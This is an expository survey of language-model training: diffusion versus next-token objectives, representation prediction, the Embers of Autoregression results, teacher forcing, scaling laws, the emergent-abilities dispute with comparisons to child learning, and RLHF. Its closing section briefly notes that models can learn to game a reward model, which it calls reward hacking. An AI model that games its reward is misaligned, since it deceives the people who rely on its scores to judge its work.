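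Training masked diffusion language models takes much more computing than training autoregressive ones, 16 times as much for the same loss according to a widely quoted estimate. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is because only the hidden tokens provide targets, and because the network has to learn to predict tokens in any order, so its updates don't all improve the same skill.

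Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models and concluded that the estimate was too high. Earlier researchers had scored diffusion models by an upper bound on the loss, averaged over random orders that are not used to generate text. Wang and colleagues found a ratio of 17.8 on that measure, but 12.8 when they calculated the exact loss for the order the model would use. A more efficient network design that generated blocks of text from left to right, with diffusion only within each block, reduced the ratio to 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 for blocks of four. Part of this gain comes from making diffusion more like next-token prediction, which is equivalent to using blocks of one token.

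Such comparisons assume that fresh text is plentiful. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite a projection that developers could use up the public supply of human-written text by 2028, and they studied the effect of training repeatedly on the same text. After one pass over 100 million tokens, next-token prediction had a much lower loss than diffusion, 7.07 compared with 10.65. The best next-token model reached 3.71 after 50 passes, but further passes made its predictions on new text worse, which is called overfitting. Diffusion reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving.

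They attributed this to diffusion hiding different tokens each time, which turns one sentence into many exercises. When they trained next-token models on the same text in 16 different word orders, the loss came close to that of diffusion. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, also saw diffusion overtake next-token prediction on limited text. Adding noise to next-token training helped but didn't close the gap.

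Other researchers suspected that the next-token models had too little protection against overfitting. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to randomly hiding tokens. It reports that next-token models did as well or better with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. Xu, Wu and colleagues then compared models of 257 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens of text with weak and strong weight decay, in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026).

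| Weight decay | Loss, next token | Loss, diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion figures are upper bounds, so the two objectives performed about equally well once both were used with strong weight decay. Most of diffusion's earlier advantage therefore seems to have come from how researchers had trained the next-token models.

Hiding tokens still helped a little. When Xu and colleagues added a second next-token loss, calculated on copies of the text with some tokens hidden, the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. The tokens it helped most with were often common ones that followed rare names, broken words or messy web text. Their explanation is that hiding tokens makes it harder for the network to rely on memorised oddities.

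### Predicting a representation

A person who anticipates a word may anticipate only something about its meaning. In 2022 Yann LeCun proposed that AI systems should learn by making similarly abstract predictions. In his design, JEPA, one network computes a list of numbers to represent the hidden part of an input, and another is trained to predict those numbers. This has worked well for images, where the network doesn't have to predict every leaf on a tree.

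*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) explains why text is harder. Suppose the last word of the kettle sentence is hidden, "stove" and "table" are equally likely, and the network represents them as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The prediction with the smallest average squared error is (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the two, which may not correspond to any word. Training can then reduce the error by making the two representations more alike. If this continues, different words get nearly the same representation, and the network loses the information it was supposed to learn. Predicting probabilities avoids this problem because the network can give each word a probability of one half.

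Dinh and Vo trained similar networks on 100,000 images and 100,000 sentences. The text network's representations collapsed in this way with each of five samples of sentences, while the image network's did not. Dinh and Vo had chosen a training schedule that made the collapse easy to observe, and tested only a simple version of the method. In 2022, the system data2vec had already achieved competitive results by predicting representations of hidden text. *ER-JEPA* (2026) describes another approach, LLM-JEPA, which keeps the next-token loss and also trains the model to predict representations for pairs of texts with the same content. The argument also gives little reason to doubt that people predict meanings, because a listener could have several possible meanings in mind and consider some more likely than others.

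### How the objective shows in a model's mistakes

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that researchers can predict a model's weaknesses from the task it was trained on, much as biologists explain some birds' good spatial memories by their need to find seeds they have buried. Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it. The paper predicted that a model trained this way would do better when the right answer was probable text, even on tasks where that probability should make no difference.

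One such task was to decode a message by moving every letter back 13 places in the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, then made less probable versions by substituting unlikely words of the same length. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They shuffled the words in these less probable versions to make a third, very improbable set. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the original sentences correctly but only 13 per cent of the shuffled ones. When asked to reverse the order of a list of words, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time if the result was a normal sentence and 53 per cent if the result was improbable.

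They explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given the coded message is proportional to the probability of the message given that answer, multiplied by the probability of the answer as text. In one sentence GPT-4 decoded the invented name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". Suppose the model's reading of the letters favoured "Annathon" by 20 to 1, but "Annabeth" was 100 times as common in text. The odds would then be 5 to 1 in favour of "Annabeth". A perfect decoder would be certain of the letters, so it wouldn't matter how common the name was.

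How common the task was also mattered. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable answers and rare tasks are harder for these models, not impossible. This may not distinguish models from people. Someone decoding a shuffled sentence in their head would probably make more mistakes than with a normal one, although pencil and paper would remove most of the difference. The result also does not depend on predicting the next token in particular, because a network trained to fill gaps would learn which text is probable too.

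Comparisons with diffusion models come closer to isolating the effect of working from left to right. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that next-token models became much less accurate when asked to give the answer before the reasoning. Diffusion models did not, because they tended to fill in the reasoning first and the uncertain answer afterwards. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared two small models trained on the same data. In a sample of 1,000 texts, 93.4 per cent of the diffusion model's openings were unique, compared with 3.3 per cent of the next-token model's. However, the diffusion model was less fluent, and the large difference may partly reflect how the researchers generated the texts.

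Later training can weaken these effects. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview of o1, which OpenAI had trained with rewards to work through problems before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It did almost equally well on common and rare tasks, but when the tasks were harder it did better on the common ones. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", it was better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse.

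*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) still presents this sensitivity to probability as a general feature of language models. But the figures are for models from 2023 and 2024, and a newer system that can write and run a short program should easily handle a simple cipher. Even so, a perfect score would not prove that the effect had gone. When forming acronyms, o1 was right every time with the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent of the time with the second letters, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the second letters.

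### Predicting true text and writing new text

In pretraining, the network always predicts the next token from text that somebody wrote, even when its previous prediction was wrong. This is called teacher forcing. When the model generates text, it continues from its own output, so an unsuitable token stays in the context and can affect everything after it. The loss doesn't measure how well the model continues after such a token, and it only slightly penalises giving unsuitable tokens a small probability. Suppose a model gives them a total probability of 1 per cent at every step and is otherwise perfect. This raises its loss by only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. But if it generates 100 tokens by sampling from its probabilities, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will be unsuitable.

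Always choosing the most probable text is not a solution. In the yes-or-no example, the most probable series of 100 answers is 100 yeses, but a real series would contain about 30 noes. *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models* (2023) reproduces a well-known example in which a program searched for a highly probable continuation of a news story about unicorns. The program ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university.

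Developers therefore usually adjust the probabilities before drawing from them. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) describes a common method, which is to divide all the scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of "yes" from 0.7 to 0.84. This distorts probabilities that took an enormous amount of computing to make accurate, but developers do it to get better text.

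Teacher forcing can also keep a network from learning a task. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan demonstrated this in 2024 with a route-finding problem. For example, a network might be given a map of five roads out of a town, each passing through ten villages, and have to list the villages on the way to the last one on a particular road. In training, it always sees the correct route so far, so once it has the first village, it can find each of the others by following the road, without considering the destination. Only the choice of the first village requires looking ahead. In their experiments, networks learned to follow a road but chose which road at random.

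In this example, guessing among five roads gives a loss of 1.61 on the first village and zero on each of the other nine, so the average loss is only 0.16, even though the model takes the wrong road four times out of five. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites this kind of shortcut as a weakness of next-token prediction. Developers also give it as one reason for predicting several tokens at once.

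Children start talking long before they have mastered a language, and what they say affects what they hear next. Pretraining has no equivalent, although later training by reward does score text the model has written.

### What equal loss leaves open

Two networks can have the same loss and still have learned different things. For example, a network could learn to turn "The kettle is hot" into "Is the kettle hot?" by moving the first "is" to the front, or by moving the "is" of the main clause. Both rules work for simple sentences, and they give different results only for sentences such as "The kettle that is on the stove is hot". If the training text contains no questions formed from such sentences, the loss is the same for both rules.

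In 2020 Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen showed how large such differences can be by training 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting values of the final layer. On new examples of the same kind, all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. But on questions such as whether "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

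*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that larger models did better on later tasks than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. Training a model for longer also improved its results on later tasks, even after the loss had almost stopped falling. Many parameter settings give the same loss, so something other than the loss must determine which one training reaches. The paper calls this the implicit bias of the training algorithm.

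A child and a network might therefore learn different grammars even if they reduced the same loss on the same sentences. Those who believe in innate constraints can argue that children are born with a bias towards rules about clauses, which would lead them to the right rule for questions. A bias can also take other forms. The networks' bias towards solutions that work better on later tasks came from their size and from the way gradient descent changes their parameters, although nobody built it in.

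## Smooth loss and sudden abilities, from 2022

By 2022, developers could predict a language model's loss fairly accurately before training it, but not what the model would be able to do. Some abilities seemed to appear all at once in models above a certain size. Psychologists have described similar leaps in children, so it seemed that the two might progress in similar ways. But a test score can jump even when the learner's underlying ability improves gradually. Loss can also fall smoothly overall while a model makes many small, sudden gains.

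### How loss depends on size and data

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss falls along a regular curve as developers add parameters, text or computing. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the network and however long the training, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If "fly", "move" and "grow" follow "robin can" equally often, even the best predictor has a loss of ln 3, or 1.10, on the next word. The other two terms are the extra loss from the limited size of the network and the limited amount of training text.

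Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these numbers the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, so the formula gives a loss of 1.94.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a graph in the DeepMind paper and found that the published constants did not fit them well. Their own fit was:

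loss = 1.82 + 482.0 / N^0.348 + 2085.4 / D^0.366

The corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, close to the original result, but it changes the advice to developers. With the original constants, doubling Chinchilla's text would lower the loss by 0.029, while doubling its parameters would lower it by only 0.018. With the corrected constants, either change would lower it by about 0.017. Each requires about the same amount of computing, so the corrected formula supports DeepMind's choice of about 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla, while the original implied that the model needed far more text.

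Both versions also show how slowly the loss falls. Halving the third term in the corrected formula takes almost seven times as much text. Neither version shows whether a 0.017 drop in loss makes the model slightly better at predicting nearly everything or much better at predicting a few things.

### Abilities that appeared above a certain size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones don't, and extending the trend among the smaller models would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples from published results. GPT-3 could not add and subtract three-digit numbers until it had 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion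 did much better.

One of their examples shows the risk of explaining a failure too quickly. The largest GPT-3 could not tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a similarly large model that worked more like BERT. But Google's PaLM, which also worked from left to right, later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters, so the difficulty had not been a limit of next-token prediction.

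Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the model size at which abilities appear, and they did not claim that any ability requires a fixed size. Some of their thresholds were already low. For example, writing out the intermediate steps helped models of only 40 million parameters add eight-digit numbers.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute that followed, cites an example from Deep Ganguli and colleagues. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent right.

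### All-or-nothing scores

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring was part of the explanation. On six tasks where scores had jumped, they measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it fell as model size increased, even among the smaller models, whose scores stayed close to chance.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo turned this suspicion into a general argument. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer takes ten independent steps, and the model has the same chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is the chance for one step raised to the tenth power.

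| Chance of getting one step right | Loss per step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 is the largest improvement in the first two columns, but it raises the score by only 11 points. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 raises it by 55 points. A researcher who looked only at the last column would think the model had suddenly learned the task, even though it had improved at every step.

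The addition results fit this account quite well. If every answer had three equally difficult digits, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would mean getting 22, 43 and 93 per cent of individual digits right. The second model was only about twice as large as the first, while the third was 13 times as large as the second. For each doubling in size, the success rate on individual digits rose by about 19 points between the first two models and 13 points between the last two, so the improvement did not speed up.

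When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by counting the wrong tokens in each answer, the scores improved fairly steadily instead of leaping. They also tested the models on more problems and found that the small models already got a few whole answers right. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, most ways of scoring produced no sudden leaps. The researchers made image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them strictly enough.

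Berti and colleagues object that an answer can have most of its digits right and still be far off. If a model gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487, instead of 9724, only one digit is wrong but the answer is out by 7,000. They also note that accuracy on some of these problems still rose from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent within about a tenfold increase in size. The first objection seems to miss the purpose of the new score. Counting correct digits is a reasonable way to find out whether a network is getting better at parts of a calculation, even though it is a poor way to judge a calculator. The second objection is correct, and it matters to anyone who needs whole answers. But a steep rise can still be predictable, and Wei's definition requires it to be unpredictable.

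Wei and colleagues had already given the strongest reply, which was that scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests. Each answer on those tests is a single choice, so there are no per-step probabilities to multiply.

### A threshold in the loss

Multiple-choice accuracy is still all-or-nothing for each question, so it can miss small improvements in a model's probabilities. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore looked at the probabilities directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*.

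They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and ran 12 tests on each copy. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems. On these, all three models performed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

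Du and colleagues also measured the average probability that the models assigned to the right option in the two sets of exam questions. It stayed at about one quarter until the loss reached the threshold, so the models had not been gradually improving on these questions before then.

A second measure, the Brier score, began to improve well before the threshold, but a model can improve its score this way without knowing any of the answers. The score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right ones, so lower is better. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it is wrong, an average of 1.5 if the right answers are evenly distributed. If it learns to give each of the four options a probability of 0.25, its score falls to 0.75. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75.

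Schaeffer's argument can't explain the long flat stretch on the exam questions, so something besides the scoring must account for it. The argument might still explain the results on the word problems, which take several steps and which Du and colleagues scored only by the final answer.

A model may have to learn how to match its knowledge to a lettered option before that knowledge affects its score. But one of the eight tests on which scores improved steadily also consisted of multiple-choice exam questions, about passages supplied with them. Du and colleagues think that MMLU is harder because it needs broader knowledge. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why a little knowledge should have no effect on the score.

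Wu and Lo (2024), as described by Berti and colleagues, offer another explanation. They sorted MMLU questions into ten levels of difficulty. As models grew, results on the hardest questions got worse before they got better, while results on the easiest improved, fell back and improved again. For a while the two trends cancelled out, so the average score hardly moved. Such trends could also cancel out in an average probability, so Du's continuous measures do not rule out this explanation.

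Du and colleagues also found that models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. The earlier finding that larger models do better than smaller ones with the same loss seems to conflict with this, but it came from models that had further training on each task and were close to the lowest loss they could reach, unlike Du's. If the loss is what matters, a small model can acquire an ability by training on more text. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA did so, beating the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

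The 2.2 threshold applies only to the mixture of text and the tokenizer used in that study. The K2 models' loss was normally below 0.95, but their text and tokens were different, so this doesn't show how far past the threshold they were.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments, which Berti and colleagues summarise, make it harder to treat the loss as a full measure of what a model can do. Elhady and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Llama 2 further on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, and mixed 20 per cent English into the training text of one copy. The two copies predicted the new language almost equally well, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven percentage points. Within the first 2,000 steps, the copy trained without English lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. A low loss on one kind of text therefore doesn't guarantee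 abilities that depend on another. This doesn't refute Du's result, because Du and colleagues compared only models trained on the same mixture of text.

Gu and colleagues (2025) proposed a reason why thresholds might exist. They mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text. Below a certain share of the mixture, the model learned almost none of the biographical facts, even after training on each one thousands of times. Above that share, or in a larger model, it learned them. The loss on the biographies also changed sharply, so the scoring method didn't cause the threshold. They argue that a network has limited capacity, and that training uses it for whatever reduces the total loss most. On this account, the model learns common patterns of web text first, and learns the biographies only when it has enough capacity left over or they appear often enough.

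If this is right, at least some sudden abilities are genuine, and models differ markedly from people in how they learn facts. A person who had heard a fact thousands of times would almost certainly know it, however much else they had heard.

Sun and Wang (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion by comparing thousands of models from a public leaderboard, 1,186 on six tests and 4,569 on six harder ones. Scores rose and sometimes fell with size, but they found no sharp jump on any of the twelve tests. However, the models came from many developers and differed in their training data. If each family of models improves suddenly, but at a different size, the combined curve will be smooth. The result shows that there is no single size at which all the models improve suddenly, as Du and colleagues would expect, but it can't show how any one family improves.

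Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that chance also affects whether a model learns an ability. They trained between 200 and 250 small networks at each of several sizes on counting and addition, changing the random starting point each time. Near the size at which the ability appeared, some networks learned the task and others failed, with few in between. The proportion that succeeded rose smoothly with size. If the chance of success were 20 per cent at one size, 50 per cent at the next and 80 per cent at the largest, a developer who trained one model of each size would have about a one in three chance of seeing two failures followed by a success. That result would look like an ability that appears at a threshold. Most large language models are too expensive to train more than once, so the apparent thresholds in many published curves could have arisen this way.

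Some philosophers and complexity scientists think this dispute is about the wrong thing. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued in 2025 that no curve of scores, smooth or sudden, can show that an ability is emergent. In their view, emergence requires a simpler internal mechanism that explains the behaviour without reference to individual weights. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, goes further and treats networks as complex systems whose abilities nobody can derive from the behaviour of single neurons. He emphasises how sensitive training is to its starting point, citing a finding that changing one initial weight by about one ten-billionth can affect the outcome as much as choosing all the initial weights again.

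These are reasonable ways to use "emergent", but they don't imply that an ability appears suddenly. An ability could depend on the whole network and still develop gradually. Sensitivity to the starting weights also doesn't mean that what the network learns is unpredictable. Researchers trained the same small language model from five random starting points. From early in training onwards, the surprisal values for the same words had a correlation above 0.95 between any two runs.

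### Sudden changes that the average loss hides

Those five runs come from Chang, Tu and Bergen's *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. In 2024 they trained a 124-million-parameter model five times and measured its surprisal on a million tokens held out from training. They saved 222 copies of the model in each run, so they could trace how the model's prediction of a particular word in a particular sentence changed over training.

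After 100 steps, 99.8 per cent of the tokens the models produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, the models kept repeating phrases such as "of the first", and their predicted probabilities were closest to the frequencies of single words. Later, the probabilities came closest to the statistics of two-word sequences, then three-, four- and five-word sequences in turn.

The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on individual tokens often dropped suddenly, and sometimes it rose suddenly or slowly rose again over a long period. Many of these changes were surprisingly consistent from run to run. The average can fall smoothly despite sudden drops because each drop may affect only a small share of tokens. If a model's loss on each of 10,000 equally common kinds of token drops by 1, each at a different time, each drop lowers the average by only 0.0001.

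In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found a change during training that was large enough to leave a slight bump in the average loss. Early in training, language models acquire what they called induction heads, which let a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and the latest word is "Mrs". One part of the network has already added information to each word about the word before it, so "Dalloway" is marked as having followed "Mrs". Another part finds a word with that mark and raises the probability that it will come next. The model needs both parts to do this. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed over a short period of training, at the same time as the models became much better at using earlier text. Models with only one layer, which can't connect the two parts, showed no such change.

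Grokking is a more extreme case. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on part of a table of answers for arithmetic with remainders, then tested them on the rest. In one experiment, a network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do equally well on the others. For most of that time, it seemed only to have memorised the training examples. Neel Nanda and colleagues later examined a similar network and found that a general method had been forming gradually for some time before its test results improved.

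So gradual change inside a network can produce a sudden change in results that isn't caused by the scoring. However, grokking may not be typical of language models. Power's networks trained repeatedly on the same few examples, whereas pretraining uses each text once or a few times. Du and colleagues suggest that a language model might fully learn one pattern, such as addition, while still far from learning the rest of its text.

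### Why layers can produce stages

Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli used deep linear networks to show mathematically how gradient descent can produce stages in learning. These networks have more than one layer of connections, but their units only add up their weighted inputs.

Take the smallest example, an input connected to a hidden unit, which is connected to an output. The strength of the whole path, a, is the product of the two connections, and training should bring it to a target, s. As in the bear's network, the correction to each connection is proportional to the error times the strength of the other connection. If the two start out equal, the path changes at this rate, with the learning rate set to 1:

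rate of change of a = 2a × (s − a)

When a is close to zero, so is this rate, even though the error is at its largest. The path grows slowly at first, then faster, then slows again as it approaches the target. With a single connection, the rate would be s − a, so learning would be fastest at the start.

In a larger network, each broad pattern in the data acts like a separate path, and patterns that account for more of the data have higher targets. The table gives the time each of three patterns takes to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent of its target when all three start at 0.001.

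| Target strength | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |
| 0.5 | 4.02 | 6.21 | 8.41 |

The network has learned 90 per cent of the strongest pattern before it has learned 10 per cent of the next. The training does not change between these stages. The wait is also longer if the connections start closer to zero, which fits Rohde and Plaut's suspicion about why Elman's network had failed on the full language.

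In 2025, Jones and McClelland tested whether this also happens in a transformer, the type of network used for language models (*Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge*). They trained a very small one on 92 sentences, such as "robin can fly", about eight plants and animals. It first learned which words tend to follow "can" or "has", whatever the subject. It then learned to distinguish plants from animals, later trees from flowers, and finally an oak from a pine.

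During training, the probability of "leaves" after "pine has" rose before it fell, even though the pine was the only plant in the sentences that had no leaves. The network made this mistake because it learned what plants have in common before it learned what is special about pines. Children of a certain age similarly think that some legless animals have legs, and the over-regularised past tenses follow the same pattern.

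But the sentences behind this match came from a diagram that psychologists had designed as a neat hierarchy. Jones and McClelland also found that their transformer hardly used the mechanisms that make real language models powerful, such as selective attention to earlier words. They think larger models probably learn in a similar order, but their experiment doesn't test this.

Depth also mattered in research by Devon Jarvis, Saxe and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. According to TechCentral, a South African technology news site, they trained generations of deep linear networks, each learning a language from the one before, as children do. The language became more regular because regular parts are easier to learn and so more likely to survive. This happened only if the networks had enough layers and the language was complex enough. Jarvis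 suggests that this could help explain why language models become more capable with scale. But the finding is about how a language changes over generations, and adding layers is only one way to make a model larger. The finding gives no direct evidence that any ability of a language model appears suddenly.

### Whether children learn in leaps

Many toddlers seem to learn words slowly until they are about 18 months old and then much faster. Psychologists call this the vocabulary spurt, and some have explained it by a change in how children learn, such as the discovery that everything has a name.

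Bob McMurray showed in 2007 that no such change is necessary. In his simulations, a child learns many words at the same time, and each word needs a certain amount of exposure before the child knows it. The only other requirement is that few words are very easy and many are moderately difficult. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 words, that the average word takes 36 months to learn, and that the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 months. The child then gains words like this:

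| Age in months | Words known | Gained in the last six months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | – |
| 18 | 36 | 28 |
| 24 | 115 | 79 |
| 30 | 274 | 159 |

The child learns in the same way throughout. Vocabulary growth speeds up because more and more words are close to the amount of exposure they need. As in Schaeffer's argument, steady progress looks sudden, here because a word counts only once the child has fully learned it.

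The spurt may also be less common than psychologists had assumed. In 2004 Jennifer Ganger and Michael Brent examined the vocabulary records of 38 children and found a definite change of rate in only five of them.

McMurray's explanation shows that vocabulary growth can accelerate without children becoming better learners. But Michael Frank found that it accelerates in children and not in language models, which suggests that children do become better learners, though not necessarily all at once.

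Averaging can also hide sudden changes. In 2004 Randy Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam re-examined conditioning experiments, including some in which pigeons learned to peck a lighted key. The average curve for a group rose gradually, as the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts. But most individual animals went quickly from responding very little to responding about as much as they ever would, and they did so at different points in training. Smith and Ell found the same thing in people learning simple rules.

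This result is hard to explain with simple error-correction rules. Deep linear networks fit it better, because their performance can also change little for a long time and then rise rapidly. An animal's response might also be all-or-nothing, so that a slowly growing expectation has no visible effect until it is strong enough to make the animal peck.

The best recent evidence on children comes from *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* (Frank, Marchman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers combined 26 sets of eye-movement recordings from 2,555 English-speaking children between six months and five years old. In each test, a child saw two pictures, such as a ball and a shoe, and heard a sentence such as "Look at the ball!" The researchers measured how much of the time the child looked at the right picture, and how quickly children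 looking at the wrong one switched to it.

Accuracy and speed both improved continuously over the whole age range. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of age, so a child gains about as much between 12 and 24 months as between 24 and 48. The logarithm of reaction time fell in proportion to the logarithm of age, a pattern often found when people practise a skill. Children also became more consistent from trial to trial. Those who recognised words faster overall tended to learn new words faster, but improvement in recognition was not specifically linked to growth in vocabulary.

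The curve for reaction time has a similar form to the scaling laws for loss, where the part of the loss that training can remove falls by a fixed proportion each time the amount of text doubles. The similarity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because such curves are common wherever a learner picks up many things of varying difficulty.

The study also does not show that children recognise each word a little better every week. Only five of the 26 datasets followed the same children over time, and a typical session gave about 15 usable trials, spread over several words. A child who suddenly came to understand "ball" one day and "shoe" a week later would have contributed to the same smooth curve. To find out whether a child learns a word gradually or suddenly, researchers would have to test that child on the same word many times, as Chang and colleagues could test a model on the same token.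 Each test might teach the child the word, however.

### A leap and a steady climb in 2026

The same contrast appeared in the strongest models of 2026. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules players have to work out by trial and error. According to the foundation's paper, people could solve all of them, while the best language model scored 0.5 per cent. The foundation later reported scores of 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in early September.

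Over roughly the same period, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, kept rising at about the same rate as it had since 2024. Epoch put the trend at 14 points a year in September 2026, and listed GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and Astra at 167 thirteen months later. The index can rise steadily while the score on one test leaps, because Epoch's method treats each test score as an S-shaped function of a model's general capability. A steady rise in capability therefore produces a steep rise on tests whose difficulty is close to the model's current capability.

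These two sets of scores can't establish the pattern that Wei and colleagues described, in which an ability appears suddenly while loss falls smoothly. The index measures performance on tests, not prediction loss, and neither set of scores comes with the models' pretraining losses. Developers had also changed much more than pretraining. These models had gone through long post-training, and they could use many tokens to reason before they acted.

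Even the software around a model made a large difference. Astra scored 63 per cent with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with a version that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The parameters were the same both times, so what the model learned in pretraining can't explain the 37-point difference.

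## Training by reward and its relation to loss, from 2022

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, so a user who asked it a question might get a list of similar questions, which is a plausible continuation on the web. In 2022 the company introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the three steps. First, 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 on them with the ordinary prediction loss. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the developers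 adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

The reward model also learns by minimising a loss. Its scores for two answers imply a probability that a contractor would prefer the first. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, imply a probability of 0.73. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the contractor's actual choice. The contractors' judgement affects the language model only through the reward model.

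Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full GPT-3. The smaller model can't have held more information, so post-training must have changed how it used the information it had. But the new training lowered scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The developers largely corrected this by mixing in updates that lowered the prediction loss on pretraining text, so the model was learning from a reward and a loss at the same time.

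### Answers that a program can check

A reward model only approximates people's judgement, and a language model can learn to write answers that score well without being good, which is a form of reward hacking. From 2024, developers made more use of tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with tests. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) contrasts these objective, rule-based rewards with human preference data, which are expensive to collect.

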